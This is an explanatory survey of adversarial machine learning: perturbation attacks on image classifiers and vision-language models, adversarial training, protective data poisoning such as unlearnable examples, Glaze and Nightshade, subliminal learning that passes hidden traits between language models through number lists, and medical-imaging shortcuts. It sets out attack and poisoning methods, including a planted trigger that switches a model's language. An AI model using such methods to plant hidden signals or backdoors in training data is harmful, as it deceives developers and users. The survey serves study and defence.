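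It is less obvious what the networks share. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task resemble the same linear classifier, in which case their gradients should point in similar directions. But Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to one another, although the boundaries between classes lined up well. This is hard to reconcile with the linear explanation, at least for large networks.

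The share of adversarial examples that transfer also varies, from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). Transfer can be difficult when the systems are unlike one another. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2025), Lyu, Zhao and colleagues tried to perturb people's photographs so that software could not paste their faces into other pictures. One of the best existing transfer methods succeeded 12% of the time with ε = 0.02 and 49% with ε = 0.05, where the noise was easy to see. Lyu and colleagues did better by using eight face-recognition networks as surrogates, because the face-swapping systems they studied all contain a part that extracts a person's identity. They also altered the lighting in the photograph, which let them change the image further without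 adding noise.

An attacker who can send images to the target can also label a training set with the target's answers and train a surrogate on it, or search without gradients by trying many small changes and keeping those that help. Such searches can be slow. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on face swapping that needed 40,000 to 70,000 queries.

### One pattern for many images and conditions

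The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal attack, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define it, uses a single change that confuses the model on all or most inputs. The attacker looks for the δ within the budget that maximises the average loss over n images:

(1/n) Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

In the three-pixel classifier, the pattern (−0.02, +0.02, −0.02) lowers every score by 0.12. It turns every A with a score below 0.12 into a B, but an A with a higher score remains an A, and images of class B move further into their correct class. In a deep network the most damaging direction differs from image to image, so a shared pattern can't be the best choice for every image. Liu and colleagues describe 2016 work in which Moosavi-Dezfooli and others nevertheless found universal perturbations for ImageNet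 classifiers and showed that the patterns transferred between networks as well as between images.

Printing a perturbation adds a different difficulty, because a camera will not record the exact pixel values the attacker chose. Suppose the light on the three-pixel image becomes 5% brighter, which multiplies every pixel by 1.05. The perturbed score rises from −0.02 to 0.074, and the answer returns to A.

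The standard solution is called expectation over transformation. The attacker simulates many viewing conditions and looks for the change that works best on average, by maximising

E[L(θ, T(x + δ), y)].

T is a random transformation, such as a change in distance, angle and brightness combined with a printer's colour errors, and E is the average over these transformations. A perturbation that has to work in more conditions generally needs a larger budget. The three-pixel attack needs an ε of about 0.017 in constant light, but about 0.032 if it has to work under any brightening of up to 5%.

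Wiyatno and colleagues review physical attacks that use printed pictures, eyeglass frames, a 3D-printed turtle and stop signs. They also cover adversarial patches, which change one small region of an image as much as necessary instead of changing every pixel slightly. Many physical attacks are therefore designed to look harmless, as a sticker or a pair of glasses might, rather than to be invisible.

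### What "without visible change" means

A pixel budget limits how much the pixel values in an image can change, which differs from limiting how much change people can see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation is almost invisible but changes many pixel values greatly. A pixel budget also treats all pixels alike, although people notice changes more in some places than in others. In a behavioural experiment, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures, including the usual pixel distances, with people's judgements of when two images become just noticeably different. None of the measures matched those judgements.

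Researchers therefore often add a perceptual similarity score. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and identical images score 1. LPIPS compares the activations that two images produce in a trained network, and identical images score 0. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) checked LPIPS against a study of human judgements and found it was the best proxy when computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier.

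These scores can also mislead. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured perturbations with a budget of 8/255 and found an average LPIPS of 0.067. Saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006. Cropping two pixels and resizing scored worse than the attack on both LPIPS (0.074) and SSIM, even though few viewers would notice the crop and the attack was visible on close inspection in a minority of images. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, had an average LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. Its creators decline to call any of these perturbations imperceptible, because a low score shows only that the measured distortion is low.

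*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested directly whether people can see perturbations, by showing 330 people bird photographs and asking whether each one had been perturbed. They recognised more than 80% of the perturbed images at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a majority at 4/255, but did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255. On the same bird dataset, attacks limited to 1/255 cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet50 from 73.7% to 0.15%. This is strong evidence that a network can fail almost completely after a change that people have trouble seeing. However, many experiments use 8/255, and at that budget it isn't safe to assume the change is invisible.

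How often people notice a perturbation depends on the attack and the test as well as the budget. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people flagged only 27.4% of perturbed images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. The bird study used different attacks and showed each photograph at five levels of perturbation, including none, which may have made the noise easier to spot.

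The 2026 paper also compared four attacks at 16/255. Ten participants saw 40 images, all of them perturbed, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. The four rates had to average 50% because participants had to select half the images. The rates therefore show which attacks are easier to see, but not how often people would notice them in ordinary viewing.

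Two smaller tests found similarly large differences between attacks. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged 91.5% of unaltered images to be original, compared with 57% of images altered by DiffAttack and fewer than 20% from each of three other attacks. *IAP* (2025) tested adversarial patches on 28 people with a background in machine learning, who saw each altered image beside the original. They identified 94.5% of the images with an ordinary patch and 4.2% of those with a patch designed to blend in. Even a change confined to one region can therefore be hard to see, though the test did not use printed pictures.

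### Adversarial training and its price

Mądry and colleagues expressed the aim of adversarial training as a single objective:

min over θ of E[max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

The outer minimum trains the model against the attack found by the inner maximum. If the loss were small for every allowed perturbation of an image, no attack within the budget could change the model's answer. In practice, developers estimate the inner maximum with a few steps of PGD, so attacks that this search misses may still work.

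In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of clean and perturbed digits. This reduced the error rate under their single-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but later researchers found that stronger attacks could get around this protection. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained networks against PGD and reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

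Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training iteration with a ten-step attack on each image takes about nine times as much compute as usual.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, estimated this loss for 186 adversarially trained models on the public leaderboard RobustBench. On average, the robust models were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, depending on the data set and perturbation budget. When Bunzel compared only networks of the same design, the range was 4 to 14 points. A few robust models were more accurate than their counterparts, by at most 0.4 points. The ordinary networks' accuracies came from published papers and model collections with different training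 recipes, so these figures are estimates rather than controlled measurements.

How much ordinary accuracy adversarial training sacrifices depends on the perturbation budget the developer trains for. On the bird photographs, training at 8/255 lowered a ResNet50's ordinary accuracy from 73.7% to 34.6%, and its accuracy under attack at that budget was still only 4.6%. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* proposes leaving the most informative parts of each image unperturbed during training. This kept ordinary accuracy at 57.2% and raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 27.8% to 44.0%, but lowered it at 8/255 to 1.6%. The trade-off is worthwhile if the main concern is changes that people cannot see.

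### Why many other defences failed

Many defences made attacks harder to compute without making the network more robust. Wiyatno and colleagues call this gradient masking. Suppose the three-pixel classifier outputs only "A" or "B", not its score. The output does not change when a pixel's value changes slightly, so the gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow. But the pixels 0.48, 0.52 and 0.48 still produce the wrong answer, and an attacker could find them with a surrogate model or by trying all eight patterns.

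Attackers repeatedly broke defences against these perturbations. Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation, then the leading defence, within a year. In 2018, researchers showed that several defences newly accepted at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major conference, relied on gradient masking and that attackers could get around them. Defences also failed against transfer attacks, which build images using one model and use them against another. The attack in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) used four ordinary networks as surrogates and took no account of any defence, yet its images fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average.

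Other defences add random noise or use a generative model to clean the image before classifying it. Randomness makes a single gradient unreliable, but an attacker can average the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, note that attacks adapted to such defences often break them. For this reason, RobustBench excludes defences that depend on randomness or an optimisation loop at test time.

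RobustBench measures robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three use gradients and the fourth searches without them, so a defence that merely hides its gradients is unlikely to score well. AutoAttack can only show that a network withstood these four attacks, and an attack designed for that particular network could cause more errors.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Bunzel lists the most robust model for each RobustBench category as of July 2026.

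| Data set and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so there may be better results elsewhere. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues improved on a leading training recipe by making a classifier's internal features resemble those of an image-generating model. Their best networks scored 72.0% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 56.4% on ImageNet. Both scores are below the leaderboard's best, though the CIFAR-10 network had higher accuracy on unperturbed images, at 95.1%.

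Perfect accuracy under attack may be impossible on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the results. Their best network reached 74% in 2024, but they predicted from the formula that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90% however much computing power developers used. Reaching that level with the methods of the time would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

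They then showed people the images that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy would also be about 90%. In about a tenth of cases, the perturbation had changed the tiny photograph so much that its original label no longer fitted. A budget of 8/255 can therefore change what a picture appears to show, and the benchmark then counts a prediction as wrong even if it matches what people see. The human study was small, so 90% is a rough estimate, but it is a better standard than 100% for judging the 75% score.

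A robust network does not necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with them about half the time on the pictures designed to divide it from another classifier. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers matched each person's choice, but the result shows that none of the four was consistently closer to people. The comparison with 17 other robust models is more informative because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The researchers chose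 difficult pictures, so agreement on ordinary photographs is probably higher.

Vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, are less robust than the best classifiers. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked versions of LLaVA, a small open model that uses CLIP to process images. LLaVA's average accuracy on four sets of questions was 54.6% without an attack and 12.5% under a standard gradient attack at 8/255. A stronger attack, which used several acceptable answers and retried the images on which it had failed, reduced accuracy to zero. Targeted attacks almost always made the model produce the attacker's chosen caption.

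Adversarial training of the whole model did not help when it started from ordinary CLIP. Accuracy without an attack fell to 36.5%, and accuracy under the stronger attack stayed at zero. Training worked only when the image encoder had already been made robust by adversarial training on a very large collection of images and captions. The resulting model scored 49.4% without an attack and 30.2% under the stronger attack.

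*Double Visual Defense* (2025) also applies adversarial training to both CLIP and the combined model, but it keeps adjusting the image-processing part slowly during the second stage. Malik and colleagues found that adjusting this part made their own model less robust. They tested models with about seven billion parameters, using attacks that need access to the parameters, so their figures may not apply to much larger commercial systems.

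Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each image before an ordinary LLaVA model processed it. This raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies. But the defence failed against an attacker who knew everything about it and adapted to it, and Malik and colleagues recommend it only when the attacker lacks that knowledge.

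## Planting shortcuts in training data

An attacker who can change the training data can plant a weakness for the model to learn, instead of searching for one in a finished model. Much of the research on this approach presents it as protection for people who post photographs or artwork online. They add faint noise to their pictures so that anyone who collects them without permission gains little by training on them.

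### Unlearnable examples

The ideal noise would make a network trained on the altered pictures do as badly as possible on ordinary ones. This objective has two levels:

max over allowed δ of E[L(θ*(δ), x, y)],

where θ*(δ) stands for the parameters that minimise the training loss on the perturbed pictures, and E is the average over unaltered test pictures. Solving it directly is impractical for a deep network, because every change to the noise would mean training the network again. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, solved an easier two-level problem:

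min over θ of E[min over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

This is the objective of adversarial training with the inner maximum changed to a minimum. The resulting "error-minimising" noise makes each training picture as easy as possible to classify correctly. The method has four steps:

1. Train a source network for a few steps on the perturbed pictures.
2. Hold its parameters fixed and adjust the noise with projected gradient descent, moving each picture down the loss for its true label.
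3. Repeat until the network makes very few errors on the perturbed pictures.
4. Publish the perturbed pictures with their true labels.

When limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, this noise lowered a ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs from 94.8% to 19.9%, where guessing scores 10%. Using one noise pattern per class instead of one per picture lowered it to 16.4%. On 100 ImageNet classes, class-wide patterns lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 2.7%. Noise built with a ResNet18 also worked against three other architectures, which scored between 13% and 29% on CIFAR-10.

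A network with random starting parameters has a high loss on pictures with the added noise, so it must learn something before the loss can fall, and it appears to learn the noise. Huang and colleagues had reasoned instead that a training loss near zero leaves a network nothing to learn.

### Noise as an easy feature

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, subtracted the original pictures from the perturbed ones and trained a linear classifier on the remaining noise. The classifier fitted error-minimising noise with 100% accuracy and four other kinds with 91.5% to 100%, but reached only 49.9% on the original pictures. The noise is therefore almost linearly separable by class, and a network with a simplicity bias should learn it more readily than the shapes of animals and vehicles.

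A pattern can be too faint for people to see and still be easy for a network to use, because small changes to many pixels add up, as they do in an adversarial perturbation. Suppose every CIFAR-10 photograph of one class has the same random pattern added to it, which raises or lowers each of its 3,072 values by 8/255. This shifts the class by √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.7 in the direction of the pattern. If single pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, ordinary photographs typically vary by about 0.25 in a random direction, so the shift is about seven standard deviations.

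Yu and colleagues then tested whether separability is enough by making noise without using a network. They placed the points for each class around a different corner of a high-dimensional cube, turned each coordinate into a small square patch of pixels and scaled the result down. A ResNet18 trained on pictures with this noise had 13.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. As in the experiment of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, the network learned the planted feature in place of the core features. Making the noise for an ImageNet subset took less than three seconds, while the error-minimising method took more than 28,000.

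*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds unlearnable data using only linear classifiers. It finds that for several methods, including older ones, the gradients from perturbed pictures soon become almost perpendicular to those from clean pictures, so a training step on the perturbed data does little to improve the network on clean data.

However, noise does not have to be linearly separable to make data unlearnable. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) describes one such case, autoregressive noise, a synthetic pattern to which convolutional layers respond strongly. This noise made the data unlearnable even though a linear classifier fitted only 39.6% of it, compared with 53.9% of the clean photographs. Which patterns are easy to learn therefore depends on the network.

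Ordinary adversarial examples can also spoil a training set if they keep their correct labels. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, training on them reduced accuracy to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. The explanation is similar to that for Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled data set. If the noise gives dogs the non-robust features of frogs and the label remains "dog", a network learns to associate those features with "dog" and then misclassifies real frogs. Huang and colleagues had found that adversarial noise made separately for each picture did not stop a network from learning. They used a 20-step attack, while the later work used 250 steps, which may explain the difference.

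A network trained on unlearnable data may also have learned more than its accuracy suggests. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues kept the earlier layers of such networks and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean photographs. The best networks trained on correctly labelled adversarial examples reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for a network with random earlier layers. Networks trained on error-minimising noise reached only 39.6%, so that noise seems to keep most useful features from forming. For 6 of the 11 data sets, the gain over random layers was at least 10 points. A model's low accuracy therefore doesn't prove that someone has kept information about their pictures out of it.

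### Removing the noise

Unlearnable examples generally do little to help or harm a network that also trains on clean data. When Huang and colleagues made 80% of CIFAR-10 unlearnable, a network trained on the whole set reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for one trained on only the clean 20%. In a test on faces, they protected 50 people among more than 10,000 by making their photos unlearnable. A recognition network identified those 50 only 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time. But a verification system, which judges whether two photos show the same person, still worked well on the protected people because it had learned how to compare faces from everyone else's photos.

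*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a stronger effect. A network trained on a clean half of the data scored 91.2%, but adding unlearnable examples lowered its score to 69.7%. A developer who noticed such a drop could still leave out the suspect pictures.

Adversarial training is the best understood countermeasure. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove that adversarial training on the perturbed pictures minimises an upper bound on the ordinary loss for the originals. If the adversary can make changes at least as large as the noise, it can turn each perturbed picture back into the original, so the worst loss it can cause is at least the loss on the original. In Huang and colleagues' own test, adversarial training restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 79%, even against slightly stronger noise.

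*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responds with a three-level (min-min-max) objective, which chooses noise that keeps the loss low even during adversarial training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could still learn from the resulting data after changing a few settings of adversarial training. They also removed class-wide noise with less computation by training a linear classifier on the perturbed pictures and deleting from every picture the directions it had learned. Because the noise is easy to learn, it is also easy to find, and *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) detects unlearnable data by checking whether a very simple network can fit it.

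Compression is an even simpler way to counter protective noise. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested 12 kinds of this noise and found that converting the pictures to greyscale or saving them as compressed JPEGs restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.7% on average, slightly better than adversarial training. JPEG compression removes much of the noise because it discards fine detail that people hardly notice.

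Designers of protective noise can prepare for a countermeasure they know about. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) finds that moderate JPEG compression raised accuracy on four kinds of protected data by 38% on average. When the researchers simulated compression while building their own noise, the accuracy that a network could recover fell from 63% to 39%. But whoever collects a picture can also try methods invented after it was posted, when it is too late to change the noise.

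### Clean-label poisoning

In clean-label poisoning, as in unlearnable examples, the pictures keep their correct labels, so a person who checks the data sees nothing wrong. In the backdoor version, some pictures contain a pattern, called a trigger, that the attacker can later add to new inputs to control the model's answer. The model works normally on inputs without the trigger, so the attack is hard to notice from test accuracy. Huang and colleagues observe that this also makes backdoors useless for protecting data. Unlearnable examples, by contrast, work because the planted shortcut is missing at test time.

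### Glaze and Nightshade

A text-to-image model can learn to imitate a living artist's style from a few pictures. The best-known tools for protecting artists against this are Glaze and Nightshade, both from the University of Chicago. *Light in the darkness* (Research in Germany, 2025) puts their combined downloads at more than 8.8 million.

Glaze targets fine-tuning, in which someone trains an existing model further on perhaps 10 to 20 works by one artist. It perturbs each work to make the style harder for the model to learn. *Glaze* (2023) acknowledges that anyone can still copy a style from works posted before the tool existed, and that the protection may not withstand future methods.

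Nightshade is meant to damage the base model for every user. An artist might perturb a picture whose accurate caption mentions a car so that a model's internal features for it resemble those of a cow. After training on enough such pictures, the model draws cows when someone asks for cars. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that 50 poisoned pictures were highly likely to do this to Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator trained on a very large collection of pictures. The effect also spread to related words, and about 250 separate attacks on one model left it unable to produce meaningful images.

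Shan and colleagues attribute this vulnerability partly to the small number of training pictures for each concept. In a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of concepts appear in fewer than 240,000 captions each. Scarcity can't fully explain the vulnerability, since 240,000 is still far more than 50. They argue that the rest comes from the consistency of the poisoned pictures. Ordinary pictures of cars differ so much that their effects on the model partly cancel, while the poisoned pictures all change it in the same direction.

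Independent tests have been less favourable to the tools. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) got around Glaze with noisy upscaling, which adds random noise to a protected picture and then has an image generator rebuild it at higher resolution. Glaze 2.0 made more visible changes but gave no better protection in a follow-up test, although that test used only one artist's work. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the Glaze team then released version 2.1, claimed it was more resistant, and pointed out that such cleaning also lowers the quality of the pictures. *GLEAN* reports promising results for another cleaning tool, trained on version 2.1.

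In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a system on publicly available poisoned pictures to recognise the perturbation and subtract it. It detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge, and removed the protection. Detection alone would defeat much of Nightshade's attack on a base model, because a developer could discard the poisoned pictures. That would still satisfy an artist who only wants developers to leave the work alone.

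JPEG compression weakens related protections too. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined poisons aimed at personalised image generators and found that heavy compression replaces their carefully chosen noise with nearly random error.

The newest work for artists tries to predict how well a given picture will be protected. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six published methods (not Glaze or Nightshade) to 300 artworks in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* The same method at the same strength protected some works well and others hardly at all, and works that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. They built a tool that predicts the outcome from one short trial and picks the weakest adequate setting for each work. On one measure of style similarity, a uniform setting left 17.8% of works below a modest standard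 of protection, while individually chosen settings left 3.8%, with equally visible noise on average. But after strong cleaning of the images, most of the protection disappeared under every method, and the tool could do little more than warn artists which works were at risk.

### Subliminal learning

In the examples so far, someone designed a perturbation and put it in the data. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model can also pass on a trait through text that nobody has tampered with, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators, fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, and ask for its favourite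 animal. The student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data contained only lists of numbers.

Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models with independently chosen starting weights, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from a shared starting point by a small change Δ. For some input, let J describe how the model's outputs respond to each parameter, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ. The product of that step with Δ is

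η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, however irrelevant, therefore moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's change, and never away from it. If the student starts elsewhere, its J is different and the guarantee is gone.

This pull was weak in an experiment with handwritten digits. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), students imitated only the teacher's auxiliary outputs, which do not stand for digits, and still classified 55% of digits correctly on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. The imitation gradient pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps, but the average cosine similarity was below 0.01.

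Shared weights help greatly but aren't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small language models on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They counted the students that were more likely to name the animal than every control student was.

| Model family | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
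|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia | Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia | Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo | Everything | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo | Starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo | Training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
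| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

In OLMo, sharing the starting weights mattered no more than sharing the training text. The last column leaves out students in which transfer failed, so it overstates the typical effect.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In their tests the effect rose and then fell as the addition grew, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions around the question. One student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them, close to the original 9%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no effect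 with full fine-tuning in three models, or with plain gradient descent in place of an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer using full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent together, in a model of 160 million parameters and at a much higher learning rate. Their result shows that LoRA is not necessary, but the other two papers used mostly larger models, in which full fine-tuning may produce little transfer.

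### How subliminal signals compare with non-robust features

Like a non-robust feature, the signal in the number lists means nothing to people and gets through a check of the visible content, but still changes what a network learns. The experiment also resembles the one with the relabelled photographs, in which a network trained on apparently wrong labels learned to classify ordinary pictures.

But a non-robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, predicts the label in natural data, and a network with a different architecture can learn it from the same pictures. People who love cats don't write particular numbers, so the link between the numbers and cats exists mainly inside the teacher. This makes the signal more like Wallace's distillation, in which wrong labels pass on information about the network that produced them. The definition also involves a small, bounded change to an input,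 which has no obvious counterpart here. The signal isn't a shortcut in the usual sense either, since the student doesn't use numbers to answer questions about animals.

Researchers are still uncertain how much of the signal is in the data themselves. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, and proposes that a student can decode the signal only if it has the same internal structure as the teacher. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher put each number first. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A person could measure those frequencies in the data but could not tell from them that they stand for a particular animal.

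Planted shortcuts make it hard to judge a set of training data by inspecting it, and training a model on that set alone may not reveal them either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on 5,000 number lists from a German-speaking teacher model, all with the name Michael in the prompt. The student never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists without the name, a student trained on the mixture answered in German for 72% of prompts containing it.

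## Shortcuts observed in systems in use

Models also learn shortcuts from data that nobody has tampered with. The best-documented cases involve medical images, which carry traces of where and how staff took them. Those traces often predict the diagnosis. Most of the evidence comes from research models that copied published designs and learned from real hospital records. It shows what such designs learn from realistic data, but not how patients fared.

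### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. They tested it on new X-rays from both places and from a hospital system in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

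The network's AUC was 0.931 on X-rays from the two training hospitals combined and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. But it was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, which means that much of the combined score came from telling the two hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so ranking each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861. The network did at least as well in Indiana as within either training hospital, which suggests that the combined test had overstated its ability to detect pneumonia from the images.

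To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five data sets that differed only in how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
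| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the link grew stronger, the network did better on the combined test and worse on the Indiana X-rays. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the last column is imprecise, but the pattern is the same whichever hospital had more of the disease.

Another network, trained to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal token that technicians place on the patient was an especially strong clue. Hiding it would not have solved the problem, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average.

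Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

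### COVID-19 classifiers that read the markings

In 2020 many teams built COVID-19 classifiers using X-rays of infected patients from one source and comparison X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* reports that most of the papers it discusses used a comparison set of X-rays from children aged one to five. A network could have scored well on such data by telling adults from children.

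In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way. Their 408 COVID-positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones from the NIH. The networks did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on X-rays from elsewhere, although their positive and negative training images came from the same region.

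Simpler models generalised no better, so excess complexity did not cause the gap. It also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs could not explain the gap either.

To find out what the networks used instead, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image's edges and the laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is which. The style of these markers differed between the positive and negative collections.

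The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. This is direct evidence that the marker affected the network's output, but one pair of images can't show how much the networks' overall accuracy depended on it.

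*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks trained to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia still learned to use differences between the data sources when the X-rays were cropped to the lungs. One possible reason is that sicker patients lie down for an X-ray while others stand, which changes how the chest looks. Another is that a hospital might reserve one machine for its COVID-19 ward.

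### What recent audits find

General-purpose models can use similar shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers prompted a multimodal model (one that accepts both images and text) to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the concepts it used most was "wiring", which corresponded to pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. Such equipment shows that a doctor already suspected or knew that the patient was ill.

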